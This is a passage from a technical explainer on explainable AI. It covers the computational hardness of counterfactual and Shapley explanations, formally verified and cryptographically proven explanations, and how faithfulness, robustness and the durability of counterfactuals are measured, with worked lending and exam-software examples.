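Weaker kinds of simplicity help with only some problems. A limit on slope makes counterfactuals informative, but it doesn't make SHAP or integrated gradients reliable on questions about nearby inputs, because the proof by Bilodeau and colleagues also applies to functions of limited slope. Gradients can also be uninformative when a model is simple overall. Günther and colleagues consider functions that follow a straight line except for tiny, steep ripples. The slope at any one input reflects the ripple and gives no information about the line, so a team that wants to rely on gradients needs a limit on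 curvature as well.

Such limits do not solve the problem of correlated features. The lasso, a linear model, is the most unstable of the models that Caraker and colleagues analyse. The team can instead drop one of the two correlated features, merge them or score them together.

A model can be simple without losing much accuracy. Günther and colleagues point to image classifiers with low curvature and high accuracy, and some training methods aim for such smoothness. A team that can't change its model can still look for a guarantee that holds around one input, such as a radius within which the decision stays the same, though proving even this local guarantee can be computationally hard for a large network.

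## When an explanation can be exact or checked

The impossibility theorems apply to whole classes of models, but a team with one model and one explanation can often check that explanation directly. This is verifiability against the model rather than against expert knowledge. There are four kinds of check, and they establish different things:

- One query to the model confirms that a counterfactual changes the decision.
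- An exact algorithm computes an attribution without sampling error.
- A solver proves that some of the features guarantee the prediction, whatever values the others take.
- A cryptographic proof lets an outsider confirm that a company computed an explanation correctly, without seeing the model.

### What one query confirms

Suppose a bank tells an applicant who owes 24,000 euros that its model would have accepted her if she owed 20,000. Anyone who can query the model can check this by submitting the changed application. Altmeyer and colleagues call counterfactuals faithful by construction in this sense. A surrogate that agrees with the model on 99 of 100 predictions can still mislead the applicant for whom the two disagree.

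A counterfactual explanation can be correct about what would change a decision without revealing the model's general reasons. Suppose a model allows applicants over 60 up to 20,000 euros of debt and everyone else up to 30,000. It rejects a 65-year-old who owes 24,000, and the search program reports that 4,000 euros less debt would have been enough for approval. Querying the model confirms this. Being 55 would also have been enough, but the program can't report that if the team has frozen age because applicants can't change it. The applicant learns what she can do, but an auditor who reads the same explanation learns nothing about the age rule. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) describes a counterfactual as "one way to change the model prediction".

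The bank may also want to say that no smaller change would have been enough. One query can't confirm this, because the claim covers every application closer to the original. Computer scientists describe how difficult such claims are to settle by how the computing time grows with the size of the problem. A problem is tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also yield one for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most researchers believe no such algorithm exists.

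*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) collects the known results by type of model. Finding the nearest counterfactual takes polynomial time for single decision trees, linear classifiers and monotonic models (where raising a feature never lowers the score). It is NP-hard for sums of trees and for networks of ReLU neurons. It also becomes NP-hard for linear classifiers if a ReLU network is used to determine which counterfactuals are plausible.

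A sum of many trees is harder to search than a single tree because it can have far more cases. In a tree with 64 leaves, a program can visit each leaf that gives the desired decision and find the closest input that reaches it. In a sum of 500 such trees, the decision depends on which leaf the input reaches in each tree, and there are up to 64⁵⁰⁰ combinations.

Finding a good approximation is also intractable in the worst case. Artelt and colleagues study the usual search objective, which is the sum of a penalty for changing the input and an error for missing the requested output. They prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a value within a factor of 2^p(n) of the best one, where n is the size of the model and p is any polynomial. The result covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer, sums of trees and nearest-neighbour models, all with yes/no features. It assumes that NP-hard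 problems have no polynomial-time algorithms.

This result is mostly about the difficulty of finding any input with the requested output, rather than a nearby one. If distance is the number of changed features, out of d in total, any valid counterfactual is at most d times as far away as the nearest, so an exponential gap must come from the error term. A bank with thousands of accepted applicants on file doesn't have this difficulty, because each of them is a valid counterfactual, though perhaps a distant one.

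Artelt and colleagues consider the question largely unexplored for continuous features, such as debt in euros. They suggest that heuristic searches often find useful counterfactuals, which are enough for many applications, but that an application that needs the nearest counterfactual may have to rule out some types of model.

### Exact Shapley values

A single query can't confirm a Shapley value, because the value averages the results of many queries. For tree ensembles, however, the standard algorithm, TreeSHAP, can compute it exactly in polynomial time.

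Suppose first that absent features take their values from one background row, such as a typical applicant. Each leaf of a tree lies at the end of a path of tests. Let a be the number of features on the path for which only the applicant's value passes the tests, and b the number for which only the background value does. If neither value of some feature passes, no mixture of the two can reach the leaf. Otherwise, a mixture reaches it exactly when all a features come from the applicant and all b features from the background row. A leaf with value w then adds

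w × (a − 1)! b! / (a + b)! to the score of each of the a features, and −w × a! (b − 1)! / (a + b)! to that of each of the b features.

For example, a leaf adds 0.3 to the risk if debt is high and income is low, as they are for the applicant. If the background row has low debt and high income, each feature gets 0.15. If the background row has low debt and low income, debt gets the whole 0.3.

The ensemble's output is a sum over trees, so the program adds up these amounts and averages them over the background rows. With 500 trees of 64 leaves each and 150 background rows, it has to process 4.8 million leaves. Evaluating all subsets of 20 features would take about 157 million queries, and each additional feature would double that number.

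TreeSHAP also has a version that needs no background rows. When a tree tests an absent feature, this version follows both branches and weights them by the share of training rows that went down each. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) uses six training rows and two yes/no features to show that the result can differ from the conditional Shapley value, although TreeSHAP's developers presented them as the same. Of the three rows with x₂ = 0, two have x₁ = 0 and one has x₁ = 1, so the conditional calculation weights the model's scores for these cases by 2/3 and 1/3. If the tree tests x₁ first, TreeSHAP weights them by 1/2 each, because half of the six rows went down each branch. If a tree computes the same function but tests x₂ first, the weights are 2/3 and 1/3. This version of TreeSHAP is therefore exact only for its own definition of "absent",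 which depends on how the tests are arranged in the tree.

A polynomial-time correction is unlikely. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that computing conditional Shapley values from a dataset is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are quick to check. This holds even for a model that outputs one of its features, because the difficulty comes from the dependence between features in the data.

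*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) finds the same computational gap between definitions. For linear regression, decision trees and summed tree ensembles, baseline and marginal values (which the paper calls "interventional") take polynomial time under every data distribution it studies, including some with dependent features. Conditional values take polynomial time if the features are independent, but are NP-hard to compute from a dataset. The marginal version is therefore the practical choice for a team that wants exact values from an ordinary dataset, although it sometimes creates unrealistic inputs.

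For some simple models, exact Shapley values can't be computed in polynomial time even if the features are independent. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that, with independent features, computing Shapley values is as hard as computing the model's average output. The average is easy to compute from the Shapley values, because they add up to the prediction minus the average. To compute the Shapley values from averages, a program finds the model's average output under several shifted distributions, one for each possible size of a feature set, and then solves a system of linear equations.

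Computing the average output of a logistic regression model is #P-hard even if all inputs are equally likely. The proof uses weights so large that the output is close to 0 or 1 for every input. The weights are also chosen so that the average can be used to calculate how many ways there are to split a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums.

A bank can avoid the problem by explaining the log-odds, the weighted sum that logistic regression converts into a probability. The marginal value of feature i is then w_i × (x_i − the feature's average), which takes one subtraction and one multiplication. But an applicant is unlikely to know what log-odds are. Tree ensembles present a similar choice. Marzouk and colleagues prove that exact values are intractable if the trees decide by majority vote, because the result is no longer a sum over trees.

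These results concern exact values, and approximate ones are much easier to compute. For a score between 0 and 1, each sampled contribution of a feature lies between −1 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, averaging about 74,000 samples is then enough, for any number of features, to estimate a marginal value to within 0.01 with at least 95% probability.

For neural networks, exact SHAP values are hard to compute even with a single baseline. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) shows an exception for binarized networks, in which every weight and activation is −1 or +1. If the number of neurons per layer is bounded, the computation takes polynomial time for any number of layers. It remains hard if only the number of layers is bounded.

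| Model | Exact baseline or marginal Shapley values | Nearest counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | Polynomial for the weighted sum; #P-hard for the marginal values of a logistic probability | Polynomial |
| Single decision tree | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Tree ensemble | Polynomial for a summed score; intractable for a majority vote | NP-hard |
| Neural network | Intractable in general | NP-hard for ReLU networks |

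A bank that uses a tree ensemble can therefore promise exact attributions more easily than nearest counterfactuals.

### Features that guarantee a prediction

Anchors show which conditions were enough for a decision, but they rely on samples, so an anchor with 96% precision may fail for a particular group of people. Researchers on formal explanations, including Marques-Silva and colleagues, look for rules that can't fail. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) calls a set of features sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the same prediction, whatever permitted values the other features take. The set is minimal if removing any one feature would break the guarantee.

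For the student at (1, 1) in the two-signal example, x₁ = 1 alone guarantees a score of 1, since min(1, 1 + x₂) is 1 for every x₂. The same is true of x₂ = 1. So {x₁} and {x₂} are each minimal sufficient reasons, while {x₁, x₂} is sufficient but not minimal.

A program can find a minimal reason by freeing the features one at a time. If it frees x₁ first, the score stays at 1, so x₁ is unnecessary. If it then frees x₂, the score can fall to 0, so x₂ has to stay fixed and the result is {x₂}. The reverse order gives {x₁}. Each answer is provably a minimal reason, but like an anchor, it leaves out the other signal.

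Minimal reasons and Shapley values can contradict each other. Suppose a lender grades loans from 0 (safest) to 4. Every loan with a guarantor gets a 1. Without a guarantor, homeowners get a 0 and renters a 4. For a homeowner with a guarantor, the guarantor alone ensures the grade of 1, so home ownership isn't part of any minimal reason. Yet if all four combinations are equally common, the guarantor has a Shapley value of 0 and home ownership has −0.5.

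Huang and Marques-Silva are among those who have criticized Shapley values on formal grounds. The objection in this case is that the guarantor feature settled the grade but has a Shapley value of 0. The calculation is correct, because Shapley values measure differences from the average grade, which is 1.5. Learning about the guarantor first lowers the expected grade from 1.5 to 1, and learning about it after home ownership raises the expected grade from 0.5 to 1, so the two effects cancel. This cancellation is another reason not to read a Shapley value of 0 as "this feature didn't matter".

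Sufficient reasons can be harder to find than counterfactuals. Artelt and colleagues report that finding the smallest sufficient reason takes polynomial time for a linear classifier, but for a ReLU network the problem is in a class believed to be harder than NP. Testing even one candidate set of features requires checking whether the prediction stays the same for every possible value of the remaining features.

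### Proofs on neural networks

Programs called neural network verifiers can answer such questions without trying every input. They calculate the range of values each neuron can take over a whole region of inputs. For example, the proctoring score can be written as 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂). If x₂ is fixed at 1 and x₁ ranges from 0 to 1, the number inside the ReLU lies between −1 and 0. The ReLU is therefore always 0 and the score is always 1, which proves that x₂ is sufficient.

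If both signals are free, the number inside lies between −1 and 1, and the neuron may be active or inactive. In a larger network, the verifier often has to split the problem into these two cases. It may have to do this for many neurons, and each one can double the number of cases.

VeriX builds its explanations from such proofs. It goes through the features one at a time and uses a verifier to check whether changing the current feature, together with those already found unnecessary, could change the prediction. If not, the feature is unnecessary too. Otherwise, VeriX adds it to the explanation and uses the verifier's counterexample as a counterfactual for that feature. In a worked example with nine features, VeriX keeps three.

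The explanation depends on ε, the chosen limit on how much each feature may change. If each of the two signals can fall by at most 0.5, their sum stays at 1 or above and the score can't change. In that case neither signal is necessary, so the explanation is empty. If they can fall by more than 0.5, one signal has to stay fixed. A proof for a small ε also doesn't cover the model's behaviour outside that range.

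Wu and colleagues argue that high-risk applications need such guarantees. They describe a skin-disease model whose explanation includes only the lesions, although patients with similar lesions and different skin tones get different diagnoses. A heuristic method may miss the effect of skin tone. A verifier would reject the claim that the lesions are sufficient if it is allowed to vary skin tone enough to change the diagnosis.

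But proven explanations aren't always easy to read. For a handwritten "2", VeriX's explanation includes dark background pixels as well as the white strokes, because white pixels in those places could turn the digit into a "0" or a "3".

The number of verifier calls limits the size of the problems that VeriX can handle. A small image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, each needing one call, and the VeriX experiments allowed up to 300 seconds per call. If every call took that long, one explanation would take 65 hours. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) presents VeriX+, a successor that produces smaller explanations in less time. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* merges neurons to make the network smaller and proofs faster, and refines the smaller network if it is too coarse.

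De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) report in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* that explanations proven to be minimal had been difficult to compute for networks with more than tens of ReLU neurons or for inputs with many features. Their program, FaVeX, tests many features at once and reuses parts of earlier proofs. It produces useful explanations for networks with hundreds of thousands of ReLU neurons.

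At that size, the verifier often runs out of time. The usual procedure adds every unresolved feature to the explanation. For one digit and a network with about 230,000 ReLU neurons, the resulting explanation covered a large part of the image. De Palma and colleagues instead divide the features into three groups: those proven unnecessary, those with a known counterexample, and those still unresolved. The features with counterexamples formed a much smaller set of pixels, and changing them pointed to a recognizable change in the digit.

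A team that uses FaVeX can still rely on the proof for the unnecessary features if it holds both of the other groups fixed. It can't claim that every unknown feature matters.

### Checking a model that stays secret

All these checks require some access to the model, but a bank may have good reasons to keep its model secret. It may also have an incentive to give an explanation that an applicant can't contest. It could use one model for decisions and another for explanations, or try several LIME settings and report the least damaging result. Even a query that confirms a counterfactual proves little if the bank runs it on a different model from the one that makes its decisions.

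Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, address this with two cryptographic tools. A commitment works like a sealed envelope: the bank fixes the model's weights in advance and can't change them later, but nobody else can read them. A zero-knowledge proof then convinces the applicant that the bank computed the explanation from those weights, without revealing anything else about them. ExpProof applies this to LIME in four steps:

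1. The bank commits to the weights and to a secret random number.
2. The applicant sends a random number of her own. The program combines the two numbers to generate LIME's altered inputs, so neither side can choose them.
3. The bank proves that its predictions for these inputs come from the committed model.
4. The bank proves that the reported coefficients are close to the best linear fit.

The last step takes less computation than repeating the fit inside the proof. For this kind of fit, a second calculation gives a lower limit on the error that any coefficients can achieve. If the error of the reported coefficients is close to that limit, no other coefficients can have a much lower error.

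Yadav and colleagues tested ExpProof on three datasets with 14 to 23 features. Their neural networks had two layers of 16 neurons each, and their random forests had five or six trees. For standard LIME on the networks, the bank needed at most about 1.5 minutes to create a proof of up to 13 kilobytes, which the applicant could check in 0.12 seconds. The proof system works with whole numbers, and converting the networks' weights to this form reduced accuracy by about one percentage point.

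Another variant of LIME first moves to a nearby input with the opposite decision and runs LIME there. This helps when all inputs near the applicant get the same decision, so standard LIME has nothing to explain. Creating the proof took 4.85 minutes for this variant, compared with 1.17 minutes for the corresponding version of standard LIME.

These networks are far smaller than those FaVeX can handle, but the two programs prove different things. FaVeX proves a statement about how the model behaves over a region, while ExpProof proves that the bank followed the LIME procedure with the committed model and settings. The applicant can therefore receive a valid proof from ExpProof even if LIME's explanation of the model is misleading.

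Yadav and colleagues also warn that a bank can train a model to produce harmless-looking explanations while making biased decisions. ExpProof would certify those explanations, because the bank computed them correctly. Preventing this would require a further proof of how the bank trained the model.

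## Measurements of faithfulness and robustness on trained models

For most explanations of large networks, a team has to measure faithfulness because it can't prove it. Nobody knows the correct feature scores for a trained network, so every test relies on a substitute, such as the effect of removing features, the accuracy of a retrained model, the saliency maps of a network with random weights, or an artificial model whose workings the researchers know.

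### Deleting and inserting features

A deletion test replaces an input's features one at a time, starting with the one the explanation ranks highest, and records the model's score after each step. If the ranking is good, the score falls quickly, so a small area under the score curve counts as a good result. An insertion test starts with every feature replaced and restores the real values in the same order, so a large area is good.

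Suppose a lender's model calculates risk points as 80 × debt + 50 × loan amount + 10 × recent applications, with each feature scaled from 0 to 1. An applicant with values of 0.3, 1 and 0.6 gets 24 + 50 + 6 = 80 points. Gradient times input ranks her loan amount first because it contributes the most points, while the plain gradient ranks debt first because it has the steepest slope. The average applicant has values of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.6 and gets 59 points.

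| Replacement value | Deletion order | Points after 0, 1, 2 and 3 deletions | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Loan amount, debt, applications | 80, 30, 6, 0 | 25.3 |
| Zero | Debt, loan amount, applications | 80, 56, 6, 0 | 34.0 |
| Average applicant | Loan amount, debt, applications | 80, 75, 59, 59 | 67.8 |
| Average applicant | Debt, loan amount, applications | 80, 64, 59, 59 | 64.2 |

The area in the first row is (80/2 + 30 + 6 + 0/2)/3. Gradient times input does better when the replacement value is zero, and the plain gradient does better when it is the average. Both results are reasonable, because her loan amount explains most of the difference between her and an applicant with zeros throughout, while the average applicant also wants a large loan, so her debt distinguishes her from the average.

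Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Back to the Baseline* that the best method depends on the replacement even for linear models. When they tested more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs with ResNet50, a widely used image network, the deletion ranking changed considerably with the replacement. A researcher could therefore pick a replacement that favours a particular method.

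The main objection to these tests is that they use inputs unlike the training data, which can change the score even if no important feature is missing. Insertion rankings depended less on the replacement, but Picard and colleagues found that 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, while 80% of the deletion score came from images that were still fairly ordinary. The insertion test starts with an image that contains only the replacement, so methods that quickly make the image look normal again score higher.

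Picard and colleagues found that none of the existing replacements they tried both removed the information and kept the image ordinary. They propose generating, for each network, a replacement image that leaves the features in the network's second-to-last layer at zero. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) instead measures the change towards one specific, plausible class, because an unfamiliar image can push the prediction towards any class. The size of the deleted regions also matters, as does whether the test tracks the predicted class or the correct one, according to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans.

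Whether a high or low score is better can also vary. For language models, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) deletes 5% of the tokens at a time and records how often the predicted class flips. Removing important words makes flips more common, so a large deletion area is good in this version.

Tests of this kind can also contradict each other about the same explanation. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare three of them. For an explanation that selects a set of features R, two of the tests are

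sufficiency = f(x) − f(x with only R), where low is good, and

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R), where high is good.

The exam software's score is f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂). For the student at (1, 1), an explanation that names only the turned face has a sufficiency of f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) = 0, which is a perfect result. Its comprehensiveness is f(1, 1) − f(0, 1) = 0, the worst possible result for this model. Both results are correct, because the turned face is enough to raise the alarm, but the alarm would still sound without it.

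The third test, infidelity, applies to feature scores φ. It lowers the features by amounts I and compares the fall that the scores predict with the real one:

infidelity = the average of (φ·I − [f(x) − f(x − I)])², where low is good

The size of the change in the student's signals determines which explanation has the lower infidelity. If both signals fall by 0.1, the model's score doesn't change, so the gradient, (0, 0), has an infidelity of 0 and the Shapley values, (0.5, 0.5), have an infidelity of 0.01. If both signals fall by 1, the infidelity is 1 for the gradient and 0 for the Shapley values.

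Shanklin and colleagues show that any two of the three tests can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that the word "faithful" does not specify what an explanation claims or which comparisons count, so a team has to justify its choice of test by the intended use. A developer looking for a fault might test small changes, while a lender explaining a refusal might compare the applicant with accepted applicants.

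### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues introduced remove and retrain (ROAR), a test that deletes the top-ranked features from every training example, trains a new model on what remains of each example and measures its accuracy. Because the new model is trained on inputs with deleted features, such inputs are not unfamiliar to it. A larger drop in accuracy indicates a better ranking. Several attribution methods performed about as well as random rankings on this test, according to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*.

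But ROAR measures the accuracy of the new model, which may work differently from the original. Suppose the exam software relies on a second voice and ignores a noise meter that comes on at the same time. An explanation that ranks the voice first is correct. After ROAR deletes the voice, the new model learns to use the meter and stays accurate, so the correct explanation gets a poor score. Caraker and colleagues found that when features are this strongly correlated, retraining can change which one the model uses even without deleting any.

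*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) adds that some ROAR results contradict theoretical expectations. Later versions of the test use more realistic replacement values, but these can disadvantage a method that calculated its scores with a different baseline. Retraining also takes a lot of computation. Comparing ten methods at five deletion levels, with five random seeds each, requires training 250 models.

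### Randomising the weights

A simpler check tests whether an explanation depends on the model at all. Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and compared the saliency maps before and after. They also trained networks on random labels, which teach a network nothing real about the classes. An explanation of the model should change when the model changes this much, but some methods produced similar maps, so those maps mainly reflected the image. They could still look convincing, because the outline of a bird is a plausible explanation for the label "bird" even if the network used something else.

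Passing this check is only weak evidence for a method, though failing it is strong evidence against one. A program that scattered bright pixels using a code calculated from the network's weights would pass easily, because it would draw a different map for every network. Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2019), in *Can I Trust the Explainer?*, describe the check as a filter for a basic requirement and propose a stricter test.

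### Planted ground truth

Camburu and colleagues used a model that rates reviews in two stages. The first stage selects some of the words, and the second rates the review from those words alone. The words left out can still affect the rating by influencing which words are selected. For example, the first stage might select "very" only if "good" comes after it, so the second stage can rate the review as positive from "very" alone.

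To exclude such cases, the researchers kept only reviews for which the first stage, given only the words it had selected, selected all of them again. They prove that the unselected words in these reviews contribute nothing. LIME, SHAP and a third method, L2X, sometimes wrongly ranked one of these irrelevant words as the most important in the review. The test can't confirm that an explanation is right, because nobody knows how the model combines the selected words.

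Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, go further by writing the networks by hand, so that they know the whole calculation. Each network has one kind of behaviour, much as a unit test in software checks one function. The table gives the mean squared error between each of five methods' scores and the expected scores, where 0 is a perfect match.

| Method | Weighted sum | One feature cancels another | A value of zero matters | Logical "or" |
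|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.000 | 0.175 | 11.899 | 3.287 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| LIME | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.000 | 0.064 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.000 | 0.352 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.000 | 0.010 |

All five methods handle the weighted sum, but no method is best in every column. Gradient times input fails when zero is a meaningful value, such as a heart rate of 0, because it multiplies the slope by zero. Both gradient methods do poorly on the cancelling features because those features push the gradients inside the network to zero.

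With enough samples, Kernel SHAP's linear fit gives exact Shapley values for any model. The gap between the last two rows is therefore more likely to come from the number of samples or other settings than from the linear fit, which is how Lee and colleagues explain Kernel SHAP's errors.

The benchmark also revealed a fault in Captum, a popular attribution library. One network receives some features that cannot affect its class probabilities, so DeepLIFT should assign them zero attribution. Captum's default version had an average error of 62.9. Applying the method to the network's raw scores, with the normalisation step that DeepLIFT's creators recommend, reduced the error to 0. A team that relied on the default might have blamed the method or the model.

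On images, the planted truth was a shape on a textured background. For convolutional networks trained on balanced data, the three gradient-based methods placed about 95% of their scores inside the shape. When certain shapes usually appeared on certain backgrounds, the networks learned to use the background, so a low share was correct, and it fell to about 50%. For vision transformers trained on balanced data, the share was about 70%. Lee and colleagues suspect that these networks spread their attention more widely, but the benchmark can't rule out that the explanations were less accurate.

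Planted truth has two further weaknesses. Hand-written networks may behave differently from trained ones, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. Someone also has to define the expected scores, and XAI-Units does this by setting inputs to a reference value, usually zero. For the exam software, resetting one signal at a time would give expected scores of (0, 0), so the Shapley values of (0.5, 0.5) would count as an error.

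If people mark the important parts of an image instead, the test measures plausibility. A faithful map of a network that relies on the hospital's printed label would then score badly. Even with a sound reference, researchers have to choose how to compare it with a map. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) bases this choice on recommendations from research on where people look in a picture.

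### Sensitivity to small input changes

Tests of input robustness need no ground truth. They change the input x slightly to x′ and compare the explanations e(x) and e(x′). Two common measures are

maximum sensitivity = the largest ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ found near x, and

local Lipschitz estimate = the largest ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖ found near x.

XAI-Units includes a test with functions such as max(0, x − 100). Near x = 100 the output barely changes, but the slope jumps from 0 to 1. On trained networks, gradient times input had an average sensitivity of 96.6 in this test, compared with 17.9 for integrated gradients and 1.0 for sampled Shapley values.

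A program that returned the same map for every input would have a sensitivity of 0 and reveal nothing about the model. High sensitivity can be correct, for example when two nearly identical inputs take different branches of a decision tree. These measures are therefore informative only alongside a measure of faithfulness. Explanations can also be manipulated, so good average scores don't guarantee that a particular explanation is faithful.

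### How far the measurements agree

In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) ran many of these tests side by side in a benchmark called LATEC. It covers 17 methods and 20 metrics, of which 11 measure faithfulness, six robustness and three the complexity of the map. The inputs were images, three-dimensional volumes such as medical scans, and point clouds, which are sets of points describing an object's surface. With three datasets and three architectures for each kind of input, the benchmark has 7,560 combinations.

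The faithfulness metrics often disagreed. On images, one attention-based method ranked first of 17 methods on three metrics and last on a fourth, sufficiency. Klein and colleagues tested whether a method's ranks across the metrics varied significantly less than random ranks would. The ranks did so in a large majority of cases for Kernel SHAP and two other SHAP variants, but in only about 27% of cases for occlusion, gradient times input, DeepLIFT and Score-CAM (a variant of Grad-CAM). The rank of any of these four methods can therefore depend heavily on which metric a researcher reports.

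Before LATEC, Tomsett and colleagues found only weak correlations between popular faithfulness metrics. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites their work and recommends using several metrics and reporting where they disagree.

Methods based on the same theory can also perform very differently, so knowing that a tool uses SHAP is little help in predicting how well it will do on these tests. Kernel SHAP and DeepLIFT SHAP both approximate Shapley values, but on images Kernel SHAP ranked 13th or lower on nine of the 11 faithfulness metrics, while DeepLIFT SHAP ranked in the top six on nine.

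The methods' ranks were similar across datasets with the same kind of input and, for most methods, across architectures. The main exceptions were relevance propagation and the Grad-CAM family, which depend on the structure of the inner layers. Ranks changed substantially between kinds of input. For example, LIME came last or second to last on most faithfulness metrics for images but had the best average rank for point clouds, which have fewer dimensions.

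Klein and colleagues recommend starting with Expected Gradients, a variant of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines, because it did well on both faithfulness and robustness. On point clouds, however, it placed near the middle of the 14 methods, with average ranks of 8.0 for faithfulness and 7.5 for robustness.

LATEC's results also suggest a trade-off between faithfulness and robustness on point clouds, but not on images. On point clouds, LIME had the best average rank for faithfulness (5.2) and the worst for robustness (13.2), while the attention-based method mentioned above had the best for robustness (2.8) and the second worst for faithfulness (8.9). Across all 14 methods, the rank correlation between the two averages was about −0.7. On images, Expected Gradients ranked near the top for both properties. LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked near the bottom for both, which makes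 them poor choices there however a team weighs the two. Whether faithfulness and robustness conflict therefore depends on the data and the methods.

SmoothGrad did not substantially improve faithfulness or robustness, despite its proven robustness bound. The bound only limits how much an explanation can change, so it doesn't show how much more robust SmoothGrad will be than other methods in practice.

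Later benchmarks partly cover tables and text, which LATEC left out, and support its finding that rankings of methods don't carry over between kinds of input. For its text test, XAI-Units trained a small language model to give a fixed response whenever a prompt contained a trigger word. On a scale where 1 is best, occlusion scored 1.00, sampled Shapley values 0.67, LIME 0.37, Kernel SHAP 0.14 and integrated gradients 0.04. Integrated gradients made no errors on several of the tabular tests. Lee and colleagues suggest that the straight path it follows between inputs makes little sense for text, since no words lie in between. On a second version of the model, which followed the trigger less reliably, all five methods scored below 0.08 but kept the same order.

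*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) measured SHAP and LIME on tabular data, using groups of almost equally accurate models. One of its measures is a rank correlation that averages about 0 for random scores. On house prices, the correlation was 0.63 for SHAP and 0.71 for LIME. On wine quality, where the 11 chemical features are correlated, it was only 0.29 for SHAP and 0.31 for LIME. LIME did better on both datasets, but its result on house prices does not guarantee that it will be faithful on other data.

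### What researchers measure and what they neglect

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) reviews 362 publications that proposed an automated metric for explanations or a variant of one, and sorts the metrics into 41 groups. Fidelity, the paper's term for faithfulness, gets the most attention, with eighteen groups measuring it directly and three more measuring it partly. Twelve groups address plausibility, but only two address consistency across repeated runs, two address coverage (whether the method gives an explanation for every case) and one addresses efficiency.

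These counts don't directly show where knowledge is lacking. Efficiency needs few metrics because running time is easy to measure, while fidelity has many partly because researchers haven't agreed on one. The neglect of explanations in ordinary language is more serious. Researchers had evaluated them with metrics from only two of the 41 groups, compared with 25 groups for feature attributions, even though users can get such explanations from any language model by asking.

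Few metrics come with a threshold for a good score. Dembinsky and colleagues therefore recommend comparing an explanation with a random one, using several metrics with reasonable settings. They also distinguish tests of a method from tests of a particular explanation. Tests that retrain the model, randomise its weights or use a planted ground truth show how a method behaves under altered conditions. A hospital checking explanations of its own model on its own patients' scans needs tests that leave the model unchanged, such as deletion or sensitivity to small changes in the input.

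A metric also becomes less informative once a method optimises for it. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains an explanation program directly on deletion and insertion scores, and acknowledges that both are only proxies and depend on the replacement image. High scores on those two tests show that the training worked, so a buyer should ask for results on other tests.

### How long counterfactuals stay valid

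A single query to the model shows whether a counterfactual changes the decision today. But an applicant who needs six months to pay off debt also has to know whether it will still change the decision then, when their personal data may be slightly different or the model may have been updated.

Counterfactuals are fragile because a search for the smallest change ends right at the decision threshold. The nearest counterfactual for the student is just below (0.25, 0.25). If both signals vary slightly at random, their sum will reach 0.5 about half the time, setting off the alarm again. A target of (0.2, 0.2) is slightly further away, but the sum can rise by almost 0.1 without setting off the alarm.

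Updating the model can move the threshold in the same way. In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) trained five neural networks on each of four tabular datasets. They generated counterfactuals for each network and tested them on 200 changed versions of it. The eight kinds of change included a new random seed, resampled data, a different architecture and small random shifts in the weights.

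Counterfactuals from the standard search by Wachter and colleagues remained valid on the changed networks in only 52 to 68% of cases, depending on the dataset. Those networks disagreed with the originals on about 3% of ordinary predictions, so a bank can't assume its advice is still reliable just because an update changes few of its decisions.

The table compares this search with more robust methods on a credit dataset (HELOC) and a breast cancer dataset. Distance is the average change per feature, in units of the feature's typical spread.

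| Method | HELOC: still valid | HELOC: distance | Breast cancer: still valid | Breast cancer: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard search | 52% | 0.44 | 68% | 1.16 |
| APΔS | 95% | 0.36 | 59% | 0.69 |
| Nearest suitable training case | 83% | 0.86 | 95% | 1.55 |
| BetaRCE | 98% | 0.92 | 97% | 1.86 |
| RNCE | 99% | 0.95 | 99% | 1.57 |
| RobX, balanced | 100% | 0.96 | 100% | 1.92 |
| RobX, strict | 100% | 1.37 | 100% | 2.62 |

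RobX produced the counterfactuals that were most likely to stay valid after the model was retrained. It queries the model on noisy copies of a proposed counterfactual and, if the decision is not stable enough, moves the proposal towards a stable case from the training data. Robustness to small input changes thus predicted robustness to retraining well. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) cautions that this depends on the model's calibration, meaning how closely its probabilities match real frequencies.

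Across the four datasets, the balanced version of RobX required changes 1.7 to 3 times as large as those from the standard search. If the whole difference on HELOC were in the debt to be paid off, an applicant who had to pay off 4,000 euros under the standard search would have to pay off about 8,800 under balanced RobX. The strict version required even larger changes but barely increased validity.

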